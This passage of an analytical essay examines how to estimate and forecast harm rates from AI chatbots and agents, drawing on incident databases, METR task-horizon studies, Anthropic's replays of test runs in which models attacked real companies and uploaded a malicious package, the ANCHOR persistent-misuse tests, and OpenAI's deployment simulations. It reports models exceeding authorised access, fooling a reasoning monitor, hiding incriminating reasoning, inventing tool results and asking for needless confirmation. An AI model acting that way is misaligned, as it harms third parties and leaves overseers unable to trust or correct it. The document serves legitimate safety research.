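On the same assumptions, the weekly number of harmful conversations would have peaked in mid-2025, before the better models arrived, and then fallen, which the yearly totals don't show. It would have been about 31,000 in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%), even though use had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. A forecaster who extended the yearly totals into 2026 would have expected more harm, although the weekly number was already falling. Agents change at least as quickly,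 so their harm rates would need monthly or quarterly estimates.

The estimated level of harm is less reliable than the trend. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so a 60% failure rate is probably too high for typical ones. The estimate also applies one company's figures from late 2025 to every chatbot back to January 2024.

The simulation gives a 59% probability of a "mitigating" trajectory, meaning a falling rate, based on uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. In a direct calculation from the same factors, the rate falls in about 82% of cases, rises in 14% and stays within 5% of flat in 4%. The published classifier leaves 32% of outcomes unclassified, so it appears to be stricter than the 5% rule alone. In both calculations, a falling rate is about six times as likely as a rising one.

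For agent harms, the uncertainty would be much greater. Suppose an analyst can estimate the number of databases destroyed each year only to within a factor of ten. If the errors in two consecutive years are independent, the change between them is uncertain by a factor of about 26 (10 to the power √2). If use grew fivefold, the analyst couldn't tell whether the rate had risen or fallen. Errors shared by both years would cancel, but the simulation draws each estimate independently, so it doesn't account for this.

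Deliberate attacks are even harder to assess, because attackers don't report how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and attacks on agents would pose the same problem.

### How one statement raised the recorded harm

The method also uses incident databases to set a minimum, on the reasoning that true harm can't be lower than recorded harm. Mengesha and colleagues had an AI model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many harms each one covered. It found two entries for 2024, covering an estimated two harms, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025.

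Six of the 12 entries were about individual people, and three were about safety tests. The other three were accounts covering many people, and two of these accounted for almost all of the increase. One was an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. The other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's statement gives the number of people who raised the subject, not the number who received a harmful answer. It measures exposure, so it doesn't belong in a count of harms. If OpenAI had published nothing, the recorded harm would probably have been much lower. An incident database can therefore make a company look more dangerous because the company published the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm.

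Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and broad accounts, only one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025. Recorded harm therefore rose fourfold in the OECD monitor and at least 5,000-fold in the other source over the same two years. The inflated minimum did not affect the result because it was still far below the main estimate of 4 million. No such estimate exists for agent harms, so an analyst would be more tempted to rely on the database figure.

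### A relative rate from shares alone

Incident records could show how much more dangerous unsupervised agents are without anyone knowing the total number of harms or tasks. Let *p* be the share of harms that happened without human involvement, and *q* the share of all use without human involvement. The rate without a person, divided by the rate with one, is then

rate ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

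The totals cancel because they appear in both rates. If the databases record the same fraction of harms in both groups, that fraction cancels too. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how well a vaccine works from the share of patients and the share of the population who had received it.

In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 27% had no apparent human involvement. Suppose that 60% of incidents also had none (an invented figure). The *odds ratio* is then (0.60 / 0.40) ÷ (0.27 / 0.73), or about 4, which here means that harm would be about four times as frequent per tool call when no person is involved.

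This would not take many incidents. If the 60% came from 100 randomly chosen harms and the 27% were exact, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 2.7 to 6.0.

It is tempting to replace the invented 60% with the 35% of incidents that Wang and colleagues coded as high autonomy. The ratio would then be about 1.4, suggesting that autonomy makes little difference. But that number would be meaningless, because the two datasets define autonomy differently and cover different systems. The OECD levels, as Allmendinger and colleagues apply them, wouldn't solve the problem, as these three hypothetical cases show:

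| Case | Wang and colleagues | Allmendinger and colleagues | Anthropic's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's reply harms the person reading it | Low autonomy | Human-out-of-the-loop | Not included, as there is no tool call |
| An agent leads the work, a user approves its proposal, and a third party is harmed | High autonomy | Human-in-the-loop | Person involved |
| An agent deletes files overnight with nobody watching | High autonomy | Human-out-of-the-loop | No person involved |

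The first two cases swap places between the two incident studies. Another mismatch arises because Allmendinger and colleagues never count the person harmed as the human in the loop. Taken literally, this rule means that no human is in the loop when a developer approves a command that wipes the developer's own files. The rule makes sense for a bank's customers, but it would exaggerate the autonomy of coding agents, because the people harmed are often their users.

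The periods and units don't match either. The incidents go back years and involve many companies' products, while the tool calls come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026. Counting calls also gives more weight to long tasks. In the worked example of supervised and autonomous tasks, the autonomous ones caused 93% of the harm. They made up 20% of tasks but 71% of steps, so the same formula gives a ratio of 50 per task and 5 per step. Both ratios are correct, but a forecaster who multiplied the per-step ratio by a number of tasks would be wrong by a factor of ten.

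Errors in either share also affect the ratio. Anthropic's classifier sometimes falsely detected human involvement, so the 27% is probably too low. If the true share were 40%, the illustrative ratio would fall from about 4 to 2.3. Unequal recording of harms could distort the ratio further. A user who is watching can repair a small error within minutes and never mention it, while damage done overnight is more likely to be reported. If harms without human involvement were twice as likely to enter the databases, an apparent ratio of 4 would mean a true ratio of 2.

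## Controlled tests of longer tasks and wider permissions

Even a correct rate ratio between unsupervised and supervised agents wouldn't show that supervision prevents harm, because people choose which tasks to supervise. Suppose routine edits cause 10 harms per million tasks and changes to live systems cause 100, and that human approval doesn't affect either rate. If live-system changes make up a tenth of approved tasks and half of unattended ones, approved tasks would cause 19 harms per million and unattended tasks 55. The unattended rate would be almost three times as high solely because of the mix of tasks.

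The opposite bias is also possible, since an operator who watches only the riskiest jobs may find that supervised agents cause more harm. Comparisons of permissions have the same problem, because people mostly give an agent access to a live database when the job involves one. Analysts can adjust only for recorded differences, such as the type of task.

A controlled test gives the same model the same task and changes one thing, such as the number of steps, the agent's access or the approval rule. A company could do something similar with real work by randomly choosing which tasks need approval.

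### Task length and Ord's half-life

Most tests of task length measure success rather than harm. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how often agents complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and compares this with how long skilled people take to do them. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time.

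Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. This is the constant hazard per step again, with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

probability of success = 0.5^(t / H)

Here t is the time a person would need and H is the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated H at 59 minutes, so the chance of success on a two-hour task is 0.5^(120/59), or 24%. The formula also predicts an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 59 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 19, minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

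The gap between the two horizons was wider for other models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the constant hazard for a declining one, based on Weibull curves fitted to METR's data. The shape parameter of these curves, k, is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling hazard and above 1 for a rising one. It clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and was about 0.37 for people.

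The choice of curve matters most where failures are rare. If an agent's 50% horizon is one hour, its 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard but about three seconds with k = 0.6. The type of curve METR uses fits the data about as well as the Weibull, yet Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short. A usable agent should cause harm in far fewer than 1% of its tasks, so extrapolating these curves to harm would be even less reliable.

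### Different tasks or a changing hazard

The average hazard across a set of tasks can fall over time even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. In the first minute, the average hazard is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving attempts is about 1.5%, although no task's hazard has changed.

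Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that neither kind of curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Tasks of the same length differ greatly in how reliably an agent completes them. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When the average success rate for tasks of a given length is 50%, a particular job may therefore be one the agent always gets right or always gets wrong. If harm follows the same pattern, a company that runs the same job every night could have far more or far fewer harms than average, which would add to the overdispersion between companies.

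Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations. If two attempts at the same task succeed or fail together much more often than they would by chance, the tasks differ in difficulty, and an analyst can allow for that. Zhao did this with METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. Some versions of the analysis found signs of a rising hazard for the strongest models. Comparing runs from different batches gave such signs for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three of the five that could be analysed this way in the newer data. But there were no such signs for any of the ten strongest models in the newer data when the analysis used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people.

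Even the stronger of these results holds only if the first part of a long task is as easy as the same steps done on their own.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested that requirement on arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to work through chains of multiplications and additions using lists of numbers in the prompt. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model tried each version eight times.

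It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version (87%), but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one (72%). Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares its probability of success, so at least 76% of the long runs should have been right to the end, but only 72% were still right at the halfway point.

Three further experiments found an effect in the same direction. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, failed more often on 96-step versions than on 48-step versions, by 31.5 percentage points. Some of the longer runs produced no readable answer and were counted as failures, but the gap would still have been at least 22.8 points if all of those had been correct.

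The longer lists of numbers seem to have raised the error rate more than the request for more steps did. They accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half on gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting a long job into parts and checking the result at each handover might therefore help agents too. The experiment can't show whether the shorter lists or the removal of the model's earlier reasoning lowered the error rate.

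These tasks involved no tools and couldn't hurt anyone. But the results are direct evidence that the error rate per step can rise with the length of the task. When it does, multiplying the number of steps by a hazard measured on short tasks gives too low a forecast.

### Failing a task and causing harm

A failure rate can't be used as a harm rate. An agent that gives up on a task may have damaged nothing, and an agent may do a lot of damage while completing one, for example by using a password nobody gave it. METR measures task length by how long people take, and it notes that agents often take fewer actions than people, so a hazard per human minute is not equivalent to a hazard per tool call.

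Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and some models broke into the systems of real organisations.

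One of them, an internal research model, lost its practice target when the target machine shut down after 24 hours. The model then searched for other targets and attacked unrelated companies, whereas giving up would have been harmless. In a later, more detailed assessment, Anthropic replayed this run with a new instruction that let the model end the task if the environment had broken. When the replay started at the point where the target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. When it started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. This supports Bouke's argument that an agent's readiness to stop affects its risk, but permission to quit may work much better before the agent has committed to another approach.

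Tests of the same model also show that a single run can establish little. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and described this as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### Changing what an agent may do

The replays also come close to a test of permissions. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its practice target, then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. Anthropic edited one piece of information at a time in this transcript and let the model continue.

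| Change to the transcript | Any action against the real company | Attempts to write data, bypass a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that access was forbidden made a large difference, unlike evidence that the company was real, which made almost none. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per row, in which case the zero rules out only rates above about 6%. Anthropic used AI models to classify the actions and is more confident in the comparisons than in the absolute rates.

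This experiment changed the agent's instructions but left its connection to the company open in every version. The banner and the note were instructions, which an agent can ignore. In the model of harm per task, they lower the hazard *h*, whereas closing the connection would have lowered *a*, the share of steps whose permissions allow the harm.

An agent can also lose track of a restriction as it works. In another of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic replayed moments near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic found the same pattern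 in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

This is some of the most direct evidence that autonomy itself can raise the hazard. The model, task and access stayed the same, and only the number of turns since the last instruction changed. But the replays started from runs that had already gone badly wrong, and an agent with an ordinary job might follow the same instruction for hundreds of turns.

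Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the three attacks. The classifier that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them, but with only three cases, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 9% to 99%. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. The same mistake therefore led to the attack and weakened the oversight. If such cases are common, multiplying averages will again underestimate harm.

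None of these tests compares a broad access token with a narrow one on the same task, or required human approval with none. Such a test would need a scenario in which harm is common. To have an 80% chance of detecting that broader access doubles the share of harmful runs from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 runs with each kind of access. To detect a doubling on ordinary tasks, with an illustrative starting rate of 25 harms per million runs, they would need about 940,000 runs with each. Scenarios that provoke misbehaviour make testing feasible, but their absolute rates of harm don't apply to ordinary use.

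### ANCHOR and the persistent criminal

Tests of deliberate misuse also supply an adversary. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) turned crimes described in American court opinions into tasks for agents that work through the command line. They trained another AI model on examples of manipulative and callous behaviour to play the criminal. If the agent refused, this model could reword the request, split it into smaller parts or return to the last point where the agent had cooperated. An AI model also simulated the email, database and cloud tools, so the agents couldn't harm anyone outside the test.

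The eight models in the study often refused a direct request. Under persistent pressure, the refusal rate fell to 0% for all eight, and their harm and risk scores ranged from 65.3 to 82.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. AI judges gave these scores based on how serious the agent's conduct was, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of tasks cause harm or that 80% of criminals would succeed outside the simulation.

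Repeated attempts also make a low refusal rate much more likely. An agent that independently refuses each request 90% of the time has an 88% chance of complying at least once in 20 attempts. Real criminals can also try again, so allowing retries doesn't make the test unfair, but the result describes a series of attempts rather than a single request.

In studying whether greater autonomy increases risk, Song and Qi found that agents often built more than the criminal had asked for, such as systems for laundering money. This suggests that autonomy can increase the damage once an agent complies. The fall in refusals, however, came from changes in the user's behaviour, not in the agent's autonomy. The ANCHOR results could help forecasters estimate determined criminals' success rate, but not how many of them use agents or how often a simulated success would work in reality.

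### Scaling up a test rate

A simple forecast multiplies the incident rate in tests by deployment volume. Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026) did this with the attacks during Anthropic's exercises. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or one per 47,002 runs. Live in the Future calculated that, at ten million agent sessions a day, this rate would produce 77,655 escapes and $379 billion in losses a year.

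The article warns that normal use should be safer than security testing, and gives an alternative with a rate 100 times lower. But no measurement supports the factor of 100, and even the original rate depends on what one counts.

| Attacks counted | Runs counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,002 |
| 6 runs that made up those incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,501 |
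| 7 runs, including one found later | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The last row uses the wider search Anthropic ran after finding a fourth incident its first review had missed. The transcripts in that search come from many kinds of test and training runs, most of which probably offered no opportunity for such an attack. Neither total is the number of runs in which a model was told to break into something and also had open internet access.

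A more useful calculation has two parts:

attacks per session = share of sessions in which the dangerous situation arises × probability of an attack in that situation

Controlled tests can estimate how often an agent acts harmfully once it is in a dangerous situation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. How often such situations arise depends on where people use agents. In the 141,006 runs, the danger arose from a configuration error in one testing partner's environment, which has no fixed relation to how often office workers or programmers create a similar danger.

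If the situation arises in one of every ten million sessions and leads to an attack 50% of the time, ten million sessions a day would produce about 180 attacks a year. If it arises in one of every 100,000, the total would be about 18,000. These figures are illustrative, and the test data don't help to choose between the two rates. The situation could also arise outside a faulty test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access, which many deployed agents also have by design.

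The test runs were also much longer than ordinary sessions. Those that led to attacks lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model took more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company, while a typical Claude Code session has about 40. Counting that run and a typical session as one session each ignores a roughly 50-fold difference in length.

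The attacks were not independent either. Four of the six original runs came from the same exercise and hit the same company, and all the attacks took place in environments from one partner. An interval that assumed independence would be far too narrow. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents.

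A rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the rate of severely harmful action fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

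Comparisons within a test are easier to reuse than absolute rates. The banner forbidding access cut actions against the real company by about two thirds. If a company's agents caused 25 harms per million tasks, a third of them by straying into systems outside their task, and clear warnings cut that third by the same proportion, the company could expect about 19 harms per million tasks. The 25 and the one third are illustrative, and a real forecast would have to take both from records of real use.

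## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

Tests that provoke misbehaviour can't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. OpenAI has tried to solve this by testing each new model on real conversations that people had with an older one. Because these conversations are ordinary, the result can serve as a forecast, which OpenAI can check after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

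Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
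5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main results exclude conversations with attached files and those from business accounts, customers' own software or the coding agent Codex.

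An AI grader looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts therefore cover misbehaviour rather than harm, and the categories differ in how harmful they are. Unsafe advice about self-harm could contribute to a death, but reasoning that mentions being in a test hurts nobody. The study doesn't estimate how often each category leads to harm.

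Simulated conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than conventional tests are. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

OpenAI's older tests use difficult prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are types of forbidden content. Over three releases, the real rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 a total of 13 times. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the older tests correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

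Three of the older tests' six failures involved extremism. Every model had passed the extremism tests perfectly, so those tests predicted no change, but the real rate changed by factors of 18, 2.5 and 5.6. In the ten cases where the older tests did predict a direction, they were right seven times and the simulation nine times, which is a much less impressive gap. The simulation's clearest advantage is probably that it doesn't depend on a fixed set of prompts that new models can learn to pass.

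### Predicting the rate itself

Williams and colleagues made 60 rate forecasts, one for each category in each of the three later releases. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

A correlation of 0.91 overstates how good the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare in every model. The published figures for GPT-5.4 allow a comparison with a simple baseline, which predicts that each rate will stay where it was for GPT-5.2. The simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with 0.87 for the baseline. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

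The formal test, which scored each forecast by how unlikely the actual count would be if the forecast were right, gave a similar result. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

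The table shows the three behaviours where the simulation most outperformed the assumption of no change, followed by the three where it did worst. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
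| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast for false claims about tools was very accurate, and it could not have been made from the previous model's rate, which was less than a third as high.

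Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed substantially. It beat a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But this split favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every category in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

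Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome, and not all of them were made before release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, before looking at the real rates. They later corrected a copying error that had favoured their method. The first set didn't beat the assumption of no change either (p = 0.64). The corrected results did beat rate estimates from the older tests (p = 0.047), but the first set did not do so convincingly (p = 0.13).

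### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users start asking for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations, using GPT-5.4 again to generate the responses. Because the requests came from GPT-5.4's own users, any systematic difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They also had GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much the change in conversations mattered.

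The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real product, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better, but testing this requires a new release.

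A forecaster could also try to cancel the simulation's errors by using only the ratio between its rates for two models. The simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. But across the nine categories with published figures, this adjustment improves the forecast in four, worsens it in four and makes no difference in one.

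Rates also changed while a single model was in use, and the median change within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues now think it would have been better to sample only the most recent conversations.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a short track record. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that their search would have caught it before release. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4. On their assumptions, this rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about three per 100,000 replies, but one of those assumptions is that the search never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

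### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat because one job can include hundreds of tool calls, and the files and services those calls depended on may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems is a poor alternative because it could cause the damage the forecaster wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second AI model to make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the new model, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

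- the record of the original run, so that an identical tool call could get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

The original record also helps reproduce tool failures, which often lead to misbehaviour. A comment on the forum version of the announcement, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, adds that unexpected tool errors can make models suspect they are being tested, in both real use and simulations. A simulator whose tools always worked would miss both effects.

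The researchers measured realism by having another copy of GPT-5.4 compare the real ending of a job with a simulated one and pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from chance. But the simulator and the judge were the same model, so the judge may miss errors that the simulator makes. The researchers had also tuned the simulator over several rounds to make this judge mistake simulated endings for real ones.

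When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex jobs in simulation, it misbehaved at close to the rates seen in the real jobs. This is good evidence that the simulated tools are realistic, but it doesn't test forecasting, because the model and the tasks were the same. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The study doesn't report GPT-5.5's rates in real use, so this forecast for an agent has not been checked.

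In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI says the new model was more likely than the earlier model to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on which code it could change, and act when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, each model reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. OpenAI warns against reading these figures as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people use the agents differently.

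The number of severe cases found also depends on what the monitor recognises. OpenAI ran a set of 21 real examples through it repeatedly, and it caught 97.6% of the severe cases. But when OpenAI removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severe cases in that category as severe. It could therefore miss new kinds of dangerous act, which would make the 0.01% figure too low.

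OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to missed misbehaviour.

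### Forecasting the worst case among many more requests

According to OpenAI, deployment simulation can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes the same weakness. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but a service with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

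Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast rare failures from a test in which none occurs. They start from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that sending a given request once produces the failure. Two requests may both get a safe reply in a test even though one has a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful reply and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance. Counting failures would miss the higher risk of the second request.

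The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

score = −log(−log p)

It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which each further step up the scale cuts the share of requests above it by the same factor. At the top end, a graph of the logarithm of that share against the score is therefore a straight line:

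log(share of requests above the score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n requests, they find the score that one request in n exceeds, by setting the share to 1/n:

highest score ≈ −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed. Part of the reason for using the Gumbel pattern is an analogy with how models' errors fall as training increases. The analogy justifies trying the line but doesn't prove that it fits, so the method depends on how well it works in practice.

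### A small example

Suppose an operator tests an agent on 1,000 tasks and estimates the probability that each task leads the agent to delete something it shouldn't. The numbers here are illustrative. At the top end of the fitted line, one task in 100 has a deletion probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. These two points give a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

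| Share of tasks above this level | Score | Probability of a deletion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | Extrapolation |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Extrapolation |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | Extrapolation |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tasks adds about 0.41 to the highest score. Running the 1,000 test tasks once each would almost certainly produce no deletions, but the most dangerous task among a million would have about a 1 in 15 chance of causing a deletion.

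If the line continues to hold at higher values, it also implies an average of about 1.3 deletions per million tasks, with more than 90% of them coming from the riskiest 0.1% of tasks. The test set contains only about one task that risky. Even an average rate can therefore depend almost entirely on tasks that a small test barely includes.

### How accurate the extrapolation has been

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on chatbots' answers to requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been far larger, although in most of the misses both the forecast and the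 true probability were tiny. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only about 1.5-fold.

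The test most relevant to agents used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. The researchers varied the standing instructions that a company might give the model and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, but by 14 points where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. Forecasts would be most useful in those cases. The model only picked answers, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent with working tools would do.

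Two later papers tested the approach, with mixed results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrected for how much more likely that version makes each reply. The method requires access to the model's internal workings. They used 30% of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the prediction was good. This was an easy test, though, because the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. The requests were also 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so a random split would put versions of nearly every question in both groups.

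Rewording a question could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance when the question was worded slightly differently. An operator who tests only one wording of each task could easily miss a dangerous one.

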